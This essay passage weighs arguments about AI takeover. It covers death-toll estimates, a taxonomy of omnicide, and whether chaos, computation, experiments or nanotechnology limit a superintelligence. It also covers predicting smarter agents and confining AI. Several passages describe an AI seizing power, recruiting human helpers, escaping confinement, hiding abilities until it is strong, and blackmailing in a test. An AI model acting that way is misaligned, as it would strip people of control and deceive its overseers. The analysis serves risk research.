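Yudkowsky argues that people could not rely on trade with the AI to survive. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but he objects that the principle assumes both sides continue to exist. If a person's work is worth $5 a day to an AI, and the land and energy that keep the person alive are worth $8, the AI gains $3 a day by taking the land and energy. People who owned the land could live on the rent, but only if the AI respected their property.

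A bargain is more likely to work if it is made before a takeover. An AI that had a 40 per cent chance of winning everything, and would get nothing if it failed, might accept a guaranteed half instead of attempting one. But both sides would have to trust each other, and people could not enforce the deal if the AI later became strong enough to break it.

Greenblatt also suggests that others might offer the AI something in return for keeping people alive. These could be aliens it meets later, or distant civilisations that cooperate with it without any contact, each side acting on its prediction of what the other would do. Soares considers such outcomes possible but says that most people who ask whether AI would kill them are not thinking of survival in an alien zoo.

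#### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50 per cent of people will die on average, and the chance of extinction is about 25 per cent. His deaths include people whom an AI alters so drastically, without their consent, that they become very different people.

His calculation starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from its own concern or from a bargain. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive isn't enough. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that such a motive protects people from industrial expansion. After some adjustments, he puts the risk of extinction from industry at 15 per cent. An active wish to kill people adds 4 percentage points and the fighting during a takeover adds about 5, which brings the total to roughly 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent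 of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The average death toll is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent of people.

These figures depend heavily on the initial 85 per cent. One reader of the post could go no higher than 10 to 15 per cent for the chance that an AI would care even slightly. At 15 per cent, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from 68 to 12 per cent. Nobody has evidence that would settle which estimate is closer to the truth, and Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort".

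In the discussion of Soares's essay, Greenblatt first put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three, then decided that this was too high. He wrote the later notes because someone else's estimate seemed much too low, but in them he also rejects the view that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He doesn't think the difference between these estimates should change what people do now, since even the survivors would have lost control of their future.

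John Clark Levin expects the outcome to be more extreme, with either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. Levin doubts that people would passively look on while industry destroyed their surroundings and killed them. They would fight back, and an AI that wanted to continue would have to defeat them. Levin's figures imply that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. However, Levin also thinks it more likely than not that a superintelligence would kill hardly anyone, because it might never take over.

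### Where the intent to kill could lie

Someone or something other than an AI in control could also kill humanity. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies ways AI could lead to *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans. It groups them by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who, and gives a short scenario for each group.

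| Who intends to kill | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots take over nearly all work and most political power. Solar panels become more profitable than farms, and people starve. |
| States | Countries give their drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation, and border clashes escalate into a world war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their governments, and one of them releases a disease to protect itself. |
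| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity dead rehearses an attack in a simulated world and then carries it out. |
| AI systems | AI systems seize power and win a war with the help of human allies. They later kill the survivors. |

A company that releases a disease to win a war belongs under institutions even if it hoped to stop after the first city, because the intent need not be to kill everyone. The categories cover every case, since either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, but they don't show how likely each one is. "Almost all" is also a lower standard than RAND's, and some of these scenarios could leave enough survivors for humanity to recover.

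The categories matter for prevention because a measure that prevents one kind of catastrophe may not prevent another. Training AI systems not to harm people might stop the last scenario, but it would do little about governments that ordered their drones to retaliate automatically. Similarly, keeping AI away from terrorists would not stop people from losing their farmland.

In the first and last scenarios, people lose control before most of the deaths occur. In the first, robots gain legal rights and eventually outnumber human voters, so people have no political power left when farming starts to disappear. The order of events is this scenario's weak point, because people would have to lose their political power before they became seriously hungry. Governments already protect farmland and subsidise food, and people would presumably demand more of this as food prices rose.

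In the last scenario, the survivors of the war live pleasantly under AI rule for a time. Meanwhile, the AI systems build a robot economy that can run without human workers. Nobody notices, because people no longer have the power to investigate. When the new economy is ready, the systems start using living things, including people, as fuel and building material.

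## What could even a superintelligence not do?

Some tasks would be impossible for even a superintelligent AI because of physical law, chaos, the difficulty of some computations and the time that experiments take. People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe often cite these limits, but a limit protects people only if it blocks something the AI would need to do. An AI could not send a message faster than light, for example, but it could take over a planet without doing so.

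Physical law sets the firmest limits, but they give people little protection. A signal takes at least 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth, so copies of an AI that far apart could not coordinate any faster, though this is still quicker than a person can react to a sound. Other physical limits are far beyond what people have achieved, so an AI could improve on human technology a great deal before reaching them. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written, about 10¹⁵ bits, would fit in a speck of dust if each bit took up 100 atoms. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that a 2-terabyte memory card, which is far bigger than a speck of dust, holds only about a fifty-seventh as much.

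### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos is a more interesting limit because it applies to everyday things such as the weather. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. An error of size δ grows to about δe^(λt) after time t, so a forecast remains useful until

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here t is the *prediction horizon*, which is how long the forecast stays good enough. δ is the error in the first measurement, and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time. "ln" is the natural logarithm.

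Suppose a forecaster knows a storm's position to within 1 kilometre, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 1,000 kilometres. If errors double every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day, and the forecast lasts for about 10 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, to within a metre, extends it to about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement, to within a millimetre, adds another 10 days. To forecast the storm's position a year ahead, the forecaster would have to measure its current position to within about 10⁻¹⁰⁴ metres, which is far smaller than a proton (about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across).

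A superintelligence could build better instruments, which would reduce δ, and it would make fewer mistakes in its calculations. But because of the logarithm, even enormous improvements in measurement would extend the forecast only slightly, and thinking harder about a storm does not change how fast errors grow. In the real atmosphere the gains are even smaller, because small errors grow faster than large ones.

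AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for weather forecasts at 10 days, while meteorologists more often say about two weeks. Beyond either limit, forecasters can still predict averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next January, but it will almost certainly be colder there than in July.

The prediction horizon also varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts estimates that errors in predicting the slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably, so chaos there does not limit anyone's plans. Networks of neurons can be chaotic within less than a second. Markets and ecosystems are probably somewhat chaotic too, but this is hard to prove and even harder to measure.

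AI Impacts applies this to a kind of story people sometimes tell about superintelligence, in which an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories building the machines that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such arguments "ridiculous" because some event in the chain would depend on something chaotic, and no intelligence could predict what came next. It also acknowledges that few people's worries about AI rest on a plan like this.

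### Noughts and crosses, chess and pinball

AI Impacts uses three games to show that the value of intelligence depends on the task. Most children learn to force a draw in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old. Chess leaves much more room for improvement, and the best computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, neither a person nor a superintelligence can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers.

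Suppose each bounce off a round bumper makes the error in the ball's path ten times larger. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes a centimetre after eight bounces, which is enough to decide whether the ball hits or misses the next bumper.

But some people are much better at pinball than others. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They can keep a ball in play for a long time by avoiding the parts of the table where its path is unpredictable. Critics of the pinball argument therefore agree that the ball can be unpredictable, but say this doesn't prove anything about how high a player can score. They add that an AI trying to get a high score could also use a magnet or reprogram the machine.

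### Steering needs less foresight than planning

The critics argue more broadly that an agent that can keep correcting its course doesn't need to see far ahead. Suppose a space probe's distance from its planned course doubles every day. Without correction, an error of 1 kilometre grows to more than a billion kilometres in 30 days. If the probe returns each day to within 1 kilometre of its course, it is never more than 2 kilometres off, and it can stay on course for years by predicting only one day ahead.

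Engineers control unstable systems like this all the time. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is turbulent and would escape almost at once if nothing confined it, but fast control systems adjust the magnetic fields that hold it in place. A pendulum will balance upside down if a motor vibrates its pivot quickly enough, and this requires no prediction of how the pendulum will move. An AI could be very fast, which might let it control some unstable systems without predicting them far ahead.

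Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer a system, since a small push at the right moment has a large effect. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but says they would have to adjust their actions daily as new uncertainties grew.

This reply refutes the claim that chaos would prevent an AI from reaching long-term goals. It doesn't apply to the story about the tone of voice, because the AI in the box can act only once and can't correct what follows. An AI that relied on steering would need to keep watching the world and acting on it, which would give people more chances to notice it and cut it off. Chaos is therefore a reason to expect a takeover to involve many visible actions over time, unless the AI found a plan simple enough to work without correction.

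### Could an AI rehearse on a copy of someone's brain?

Some people expect a superintelligence to have almost unlimited power to persuade. One proposed method is to simulate a person's brain, try thousands of sentences on the simulation, and then use the most effective one on the real person.

AI Impacts argues that chaos would stop a superintelligence from reliably predicting how a person will respond by simulating their brain. Where a brain's activity is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. Far simpler brains have also been hard to simulate. Researchers have known since 1986 how all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* connect, but by 2023 nobody had made a simulation that behaved like the worm, partly because of a lack of funding.

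The same argument weakens a more unusual threat, in which an AI says it will create many copies of someone and torture the copies unless the person obeys. The threat is supposed to work because the person can't tell whether they are the original or a copy. If the AI can't make a good enough copy, the person has much less reason to suspect they are a copy, though a frightened person might obey anyway.

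People are still predictable in many ways. Someone asked by a friend to pass the salt will usually pass it, whatever their individual neurons are doing. AI Impacts says that some brain activity isn't chaotic, and that some chaotic brain activity has stable averages. It also thinks it's plausible that the limit on persuasion is fairly low. It suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have achieved, but had not yet done so.

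But persuasion does not usually require predicting exactly what one person will do. If a message persuades one reader in a thousand, sending it to a million people will win over about a thousand of them, even if nobody can predict which ones. In conversation, a speaker can also steer by watching the listener's reactions and changing approach. Chaos makes it very unlikely that an AI could find a sentence guaranteed to control a particular person, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could recruit enough helpers from a large population.

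### Does intelligence help less over long periods?

In *AI will change the world*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a more general argument from unpredictability. They accept that AI will surpass humans in many technical fields, including hacking and parts of science, but doubt that it would have much advantage in setting strategy for a company or a country over many years. They argue that sophisticated forecasts beat simple ones in the short run, but both get worse as the horizon grows, until extra intelligence no longer makes a forecast better than a rule of thumb.

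Barak and Edelman also think people should compare a scheming AI that has long-term goals with humans aided by AI, instead of humans alone. Its opponents would have their own AI systems for writing secure software, detecting attacks and designing equipment. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, if any.

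Their evidence is a set of cognitive scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, grouped by the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 |
| Economists | 7.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores on cognitive tests. But the heads of larger companies average only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, roughly in the top fifth.

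This is weak evidence about a superintelligence. AI Impacts points out that leaders may need charisma as well as intelligence, and selecting for both would lower their average score on either one. In the table, the heads of larger companies also score higher than the heads of small ones, which suggests that intelligence matters to leadership. All these men fall within the ordinary human range, so we can infer little from their scores about an agent far outside it.

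One reader of the essay also objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a decisive advantage, so showing that most long-term strategies are useless isn't enough. Another disputed how Barak and Edelman sort occupations, pointing out that mathematicians spent decades on the programme that led to a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, while many chief executives worry mainly about the next quarter.

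AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence helps less in chaotic settings, but thinks humans with narrow AI tools probably could not compete with a superintelligence. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them are difficult skills, and people are bad at many things that are perfectly predictable. A superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than expected, but it need not be close to zero.

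Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train an AI to carry out long tasks. Suppose an AI learns by trial and error and receives a reward only at the end of a task. If each step carries a 1 per cent chance of reaching a dead end, the AI completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. It completes a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. Nobody can replay a decade of politics to give it more attempts, the way a chess program can replay a position.

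Developers can partly get around this obstacle by rewarding progress along the way or by starting with a model that already knows how to do most of the steps. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model, and AI agents have since learned to complete much longer tasks. Those tasks still take only hours or days, so success at them does not show who would be better at planning over ten years.

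### Assumed limits on computation

Some problems seem to need so much computation that no machine could solve them in practice. Some limits on computation have been proved, but experts merely believe in many others. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running, and this applies to a superintelligence too. One of the best-known conjectured limits was disproved in October 2026.

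3-SAT is a logic puzzle with n variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, which for 300 variables is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Cleverer methods had reduced the exponent, but only to a smaller multiple of n. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that every possible method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than zero. Computer scientists then used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too.

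An OpenAI model refuted it. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is roughly proportional to n log log n/√(log n). As n grows, this becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any c. Anthropic found a separate refutation. According to its paper *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model discovered the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

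Experts had believed in such limits largely because nobody had got past them. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces notes from two years earlier on why people believed several similar conjectures. The first reason given for each was that many people had worked on the problem without finding a faster method, though according to the notes this "is not mathematical evidence". Decades of human failure are an especially poor guide to what a more capable mind could do.

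However, the refutation has not made any real puzzle easier, so the limit remains in practice, at least until somebody finds a better algorithm. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such an input. The algorithm is also no help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. It does not settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

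AI also still fails to solve many problems in mathematics. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems earlier that month, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given.

Anyone relying on a hard problem to contain an AI, such as a code that nobody knows how to break, should ask whether the difficulty is proved or assumed. Even a proof may offer less protection than it seems to, because most hardness results concern the worst case, while an AI would usually need only a good enough answer to an ordinary case. For example, a delivery company can deliver its parcels without finding the shortest possible route.

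### What only experiments can reveal

An AI would also need information that nobody has yet collected. Suppose a million theories fit everything known about some new material, and each experiment has two possible results. Being sure of identifying the correct theory would take at least 20 experiments, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A researcher who tested the theories one at a time might need hundreds of thousands. A superintelligence could get much closer to 20, but it could not identify the correct theory without doing any experiments.

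If a project needed 20 experiments, and each took a week and depended on the result of the last, the work would take 20 weeks however fast the AI could think. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* argues that a superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times faster than people and that the need for physical tests would probably not hinder it much. How much tests would slow it depends on how many experiments must wait for earlier ones and how long each takes, which varies greatly between fields. Slow factories and human resistance would cause further delays.

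### Molecular nanotechnology as a test case

All these limits bear on one of the most disputed routes to extinction. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed factories so small that they could build objects molecule by molecule. Open Philanthropy describes them as using very small, mobile "assemblers". If assemblers could build more assemblers, their numbers could grow exponentially. If each one copied itself every day, a single assembler would become more than a billion in a month, given enough energy and raw material.

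Most of what scientists now call nanotechnology is different from atomically precise manufacturing. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* notes that carbon nanotubes and folded DNA do not let anyone program the manufacture of large objects. Drexler later set out the engineering in more detail in *Nanosystems*. Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* finds that the book's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower or weaker than Drexler suggested. But scientists have published only a handful of relevant experiments.

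Yudkowsky used the idea in a scenario that became well known in 2022. A superintelligence arranges the construction of tiny machines he called "diamondoid bacteria". They copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world in the atmosphere, and kill everyone at the same moment. He offered this as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least as well as a plan he had thought of himself.

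The scenario would remove most of the obstacles to other routes. The AI would not need large factories or an army of robots, remote islands would offer no protection, and people would not have time to organise a response. If such machines are possible and an AI could develop them quickly and secretly, killing everyone would be much easier than the RAND study of pandemics and nuclear war suggests.

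#### What scientists had built

In 2023 a pseudonymous computational physicist investigated how close anyone had come. The physicist found that Yudkowsky had apparently invented the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", but that it was based on a real research programme. From the early 2000s, a group that included Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle tried to develop a way to build with diamond-like materials by pushing individual atoms into place. The group hoped to complete the first three of four stages by 2023 and to sell working nanofactories by 2030.

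Almost all their work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that would carry two carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. At this scale the tool has to bond to the atoms to hold them, and then break that bond without breaking the one between the atoms and the surface. The physicist compares this to gluing a brick to your hand, gluing the brick to a wall, and then pulling your hand away.

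In the simulations, the carbon atoms tended to come away with the tool, because pulling them off the diamond took less energy than detaching them from the tool. One version of the tool failed in four attempts out of five, and another failed every time. A later paper reported that the better tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, which the physicist found hard to believe. The tools could also ruin each other if they touched, a serious problem for a factory that would need huge numbers of them.

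Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. It spent ten months working with diamond and got a few blurred images of the surface. Without clear images, nobody could tell whether an atom had ended up in the right place.

Diamond caused trouble partly because it is so hard. The team's microscope moved an extremely fine tip over the surface. Researchers can repair a damaged tip on silicon by gently pressing it into the sample, but on diamond they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Diamond surfaces are also much more difficult to prepare. The team switched to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch made of atoms. The wider project gradually ended in the early 2010s.

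Moriarty told the physicist that the world was a very long way from Yudkowsky's scenario. Scientists had first moved single atoms more than 30 years earlier, but nobody had used the technique to build even a simple three-dimensional structure. The physicist guessed that Drexler's factories would take at least another 60 years at the existing rate of research, if they ever worked. In 1999, Yudkowsky wrongly guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

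The physicist expected AI to speed up parts of the work but doubted that it could remove the need for experiments. Exact quantum calculations take impossibly long for all but tiny systems, so researchers have to use approximations and check them in the laboratory. Preparing samples and repairing equipment would still take time. An AI could build an automated laboratory to help, but it would have to use ordinary technology, and the physicist thought people would have a good chance of noticing.

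#### The replies

Critics replied that the investigation showed how hard the problem was for a few underfunded humans, but was little evidence of what a superintelligence could do. The physicist had considered only the next decade or so, and had assumed there would be no intelligence explosion in that time. The estimate of 60 years is a reasonable guess about human progress, but it would be of little use if AI were doing the research thousands of times faster. Moriarty's difficulties are harder to dismiss, because a worn microscope tip held up his team and the earlier calculations had not predicted it.

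Another reply is that self-copying machines need not be made of diamond. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* points out that algae already use sunlight to copy themselves, and that some can double their numbers in less than a day. Their cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by following genetic instructions. An AI might learn to use ribosomes in new ways or design something better.

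The supplement argues that there is plenty of room to improve on what evolution has produced, because evolution works slowly and can't plan ahead. Even a mutation that increases reproductive success by 3 per cent takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. If an improvement needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population, one individual in 100,000 will have all five. Evolution would rarely produce such an improvement, but an engineer could make all five changes at once. Proteins also hold their shape mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. The supplement says these weak forces made proteins easier to evolve, since small changes often produced something useful.

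Algae prove that tiny solar-powered machines can copy themselves. But algae need water and nutrients, other organisms eat them, and they have not taken over the planet in more than a billion years. The scenario requires machines that can survive in the open air, spread everywhere, evade detection and kill people on command. No living thing does all of this. As with engineered viruses, that is only weak evidence that it is impossible, but an AI would still have to discover how to make such a machine. Each new ability would bring problems that only experiments could reveal.

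#### Does the 2025 book still rely on it?

Yudkowsky and Soares kept the idea. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page of their book's supplement, lists tiny molecular machines and artificial ribosomes among the technologies in the story that ends the book. They describe the ending as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible", but they call the exact technologies speculative and say it "doesn't actually matter" how close a superintelligence could get to the physical limits.

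So they still expect nanotechnology to play a part, but they do not present it as necessary to their argument. Yudkowsky has often said the same about his earlier scenario. Their underlying claim is that a superintelligence would find some way to win, and they use nanotechnology to illustrate how effective that way might be. This makes the claim much harder to refute, since disproving one example doesn't rule out other ways to win, but it also means the example can't provide much support for the claim.

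### If nanotechnology fails

Without nanotechnology, a sudden and silent extinction is much less plausible. Nobody has described another way for an AI to kill everyone within seconds while its activities went unnoticed. To outlive humanity, the AI would then need power stations, chip plants and robots, and would have to build them while people could still interfere.

The case for a takeover is less affected. Karnofsky deliberately avoided relying on overwhelming inventions in his argument about hundreds of millions of AI workers, and gradual disempowerment needs no new weapon. Some researchers who take the risk seriously consider nanotechnology almost irrelevant, because they expect weaker AI systems to overtake humanity before any system could invent it.

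If a technology turns out to be impossible, how far someone should lower their estimate of the risk depends on what an AI would do instead. Suppose a person thinks a misaligned superintelligence would have a 40 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that nanotechnology accounts for half of this. If they learned that nanotechnology was impossible, they should still put the risk above 20 per cent, because an AI that would have used it would try something else. If another method worked in a quarter of those cases, the estimate would fall to 25 per cent.

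## How can anyone reason about an opponent smarter than themselves?

People who think a superintelligence would find some way to win cannot say what that way would be, and they think this is to be expected. The novelist Vernor Vinge met the same problem when he tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

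*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference website to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, states that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a setting too complicated for perfect play. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its exact moves.

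*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction that no person can always predict a superintelligence's decisions. If someone could, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. The proof rules out only exact and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still do better than chance, and even a beginner can often guess that Deep Blue will recapture when its queen is taken.

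One reader of the Arbital article objected that a person could work out Deep Blue's exact move by following its program with pen and paper. That is possible in theory, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, and over a thousand years to reproduce a move that took it three minutes. The principle is therefore about what people can predict without a machine's help and in time to use it.

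### Predicting the result without the moves

People can still predict who will win. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares this to getting a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't guess the next turn but is fairly sure the car will reach the airport. This state of mind is called *Vingean uncertainty*. As a chess program gets stronger, a human opponent becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of losing.

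Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the idea precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and its opponent, who knows little more than the rules, gives each a 5 per cent chance of being played. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using the opponent's forecast, so it also has a 5 per cent chance of making each move. The opponent has the same forecast of the next move for both players, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If only one of the 20 moves in each position were good enough, RandomBlue would find it ten times in a row about once in ten trillion attempts.

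When every move has a 5 per cent chance, no move is more surprising than any other. Suppose instead that the opponent knows some chess, and gives an obvious capture a 60 per cent chance and a move that leaves a rook undefended a 1 per cent chance. If Deep Blue leaves the rook undefended, that is bad news for the opponent. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so it must have rated this one above the capture, probably because it found something the opponent missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has only made an unlikely random choice, and the opponent can probably take the rook.

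Identical forecasts of the moves can go with opposite forecasts of the result only because people have limited computing power. Someone with unlimited computing power could multiply the probabilities along every possible line of play, so the same probabilities would always give the same forecast of the result. They would not need the 5 per cent figures anyway, since they could calculate Deep Blue's actual move. Real people can do neither. With 20 choices a turn, ten moves by each side already allow about 10²⁶ sequences. The opponent is confident in Deep Blue because they know it searches for winning moves and is good at finding them, and the forecast of the next move does not include that knowledge.

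One objection in the discussion *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* is that coin tosses also have predictable totals. Nobody can predict a single toss, but a thousand tosses will almost certainly produce between 450 and 550 heads. However, that total follows from the chance of heads on each toss, whereas Deep Blue's victory does not follow from the probabilities its opponent assigns to Deep Blue's moves.

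People may also be able to predict an agent's means without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, someone finds an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could work out that it was built to move energy efficiently, even if they didn't know what the energy was for. Instrumental convergence similarly makes an agent's interest in resources easier to predict than its final goal.

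Yampolskiy quotes bolder predictions. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought economics would predict some of the behaviour of competing AIs. Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Nielsen's method is more reliable, because Bostrom's prediction of an expanding sphere depends on the AI wanting more space.

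### Plans that people could not recognise

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that this depends on the setting. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

An AI may find a surprising solution just because it searched where people don't look, so the surprise is not in itself a sign of superior intelligence. Researchers once used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and error, to make a circuit that would produce a regular signal. The algorithm wasn't more intelligent than an engineer, but it arranged the transistors into a radio that picked up a signal from nearby equipment.

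*Strong* uncontainability also involves facts that people don't know. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand the idea of running river water through it, but would not recognize an exact plan for an air conditioner as a way to cool it. An air conditioner heats a gas by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand and cool. A person who didn't know how pressure affects temperature would have no reason to expect this to work. If a superintelligence had a similar advantage over us, checking its plans before it carried them out would not be enough to keep people safe.

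*Strong uncontainability*, an article on the AI risk forum LessWrong, gives arguments for and against the idea that people can know the limits of what a smarter agent could do. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, so there may be ways to influence people that nobody has thought of. People in past centuries could not have foreseen later technology, and ours is unlikely to be the first century to know all the laws of nature. But people understand some subjects very well. Chemists, for example, can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

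The historical argument should worry anyone who claims to know every possible technology, but it doesn't show that everything we believe about limits is wrong. Medieval people knew that water doesn't flow uphill by itself, and that is still true. But this limit was a poor guide to what people would be able to do, because engineers now move water uphill with pumps.

### Rich and closed domains

Vinge's principle fails when people already know the best play, as they do in noughts and crosses. A *rich domain* is a setting, such as chess or the real world, that is too complicated for anyone to know the best play. LessWrong's *Logical game* uses the term more narrowly. It does not count chess as rich if the board and its rules are the whole universe, but does count a chess game between two people in a room.

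The room where a game is played allows moves that are not in the rule book. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* mentions bribing the referee, drugging the opponent and swapping pieces while nobody is looking. Even real-world noughts and crosses is rich in this sense. Anyone who wants to confine an AI to a closed domain therefore has to close off its surroundings as well as its task. The LessWrong article on strong uncontainability leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in such confinement, under the best conditions, is more like 20 per cent or 80 per cent.

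### Could anything count against the argument?

In the article on the five scenarios, Walsh calls this argument an "annoying catch-22" because if people would have to be superintelligent to predict what a superintelligence could do, nobody has to describe the danger. Walsh compares asking people for that prediction to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war.

The comparison is a little unfair to people, who, unlike dogs, can conclude that a smarter being such as an AI may have abilities they don't understand. Someone in the eleventh century could sensibly have bet that later generations would find better ways to cool a house, without being able to name one. Walsh is right, though, that such a bet gives very little information about what will happen.

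The argument from superior intelligence also doesn't show whether the result will be good. A superintelligence that wanted to protect people would presumably also find methods nobody had thought of. The argument therefore supports claim 4, that the system has a route to great harm, only for someone who has other reasons to think the system would act against people.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits any evidence. The three run an AI company, so they have an interest in the matter. They point out that Yudkowsky and Soares treat current models' friendly behaviour as very little evidence of what the models want, because companies trained them to behave that way. They reply that one could be just as suspicious of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since poisoners also share food.

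*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) describes a similar pattern in theology. Sceptical theists say that suffering is not good evidence against God's existence, because God may have reasons for it that people can't understand. Their critics reply that anyone who believed this would not know whether to rescue an injured child, since the child's suffering might serve a greater good.

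Danaher challenges Bostrom's idea of a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it is too strong for people to stop. If good behaviour can never reassure anyone, a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. Danaher suggests, not very seriously, that Google's self-driving car could be one. One possible conclusion is that the idea is absurd and people should go on trusting careful tests. The other is that Bostrom is right, in which case people should be far more alarmed than he is and shut down AI research.

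According to probability theory, how much a test should reassure people depends on how often a misaligned system would pass it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system is misaligned, and that an aligned system would always pass. If a misaligned system would pass 90 per cent of the time, ten independent passes should lower the estimate to about 26 per cent. If a misaligned system would also always pass, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent however many tests there are. The tests then provide no evidence either way, so the 50 per cent needs some other justification.

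By the same reasoning, no one can count only the evidence that suits them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail by Claude, among other misbehaviour, as support for their theory that AI systems have alien drives. If blackmail in a test makes the theory more likely, a test without blackmail must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly. Barnett and colleagues also think the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite is more human than alien.

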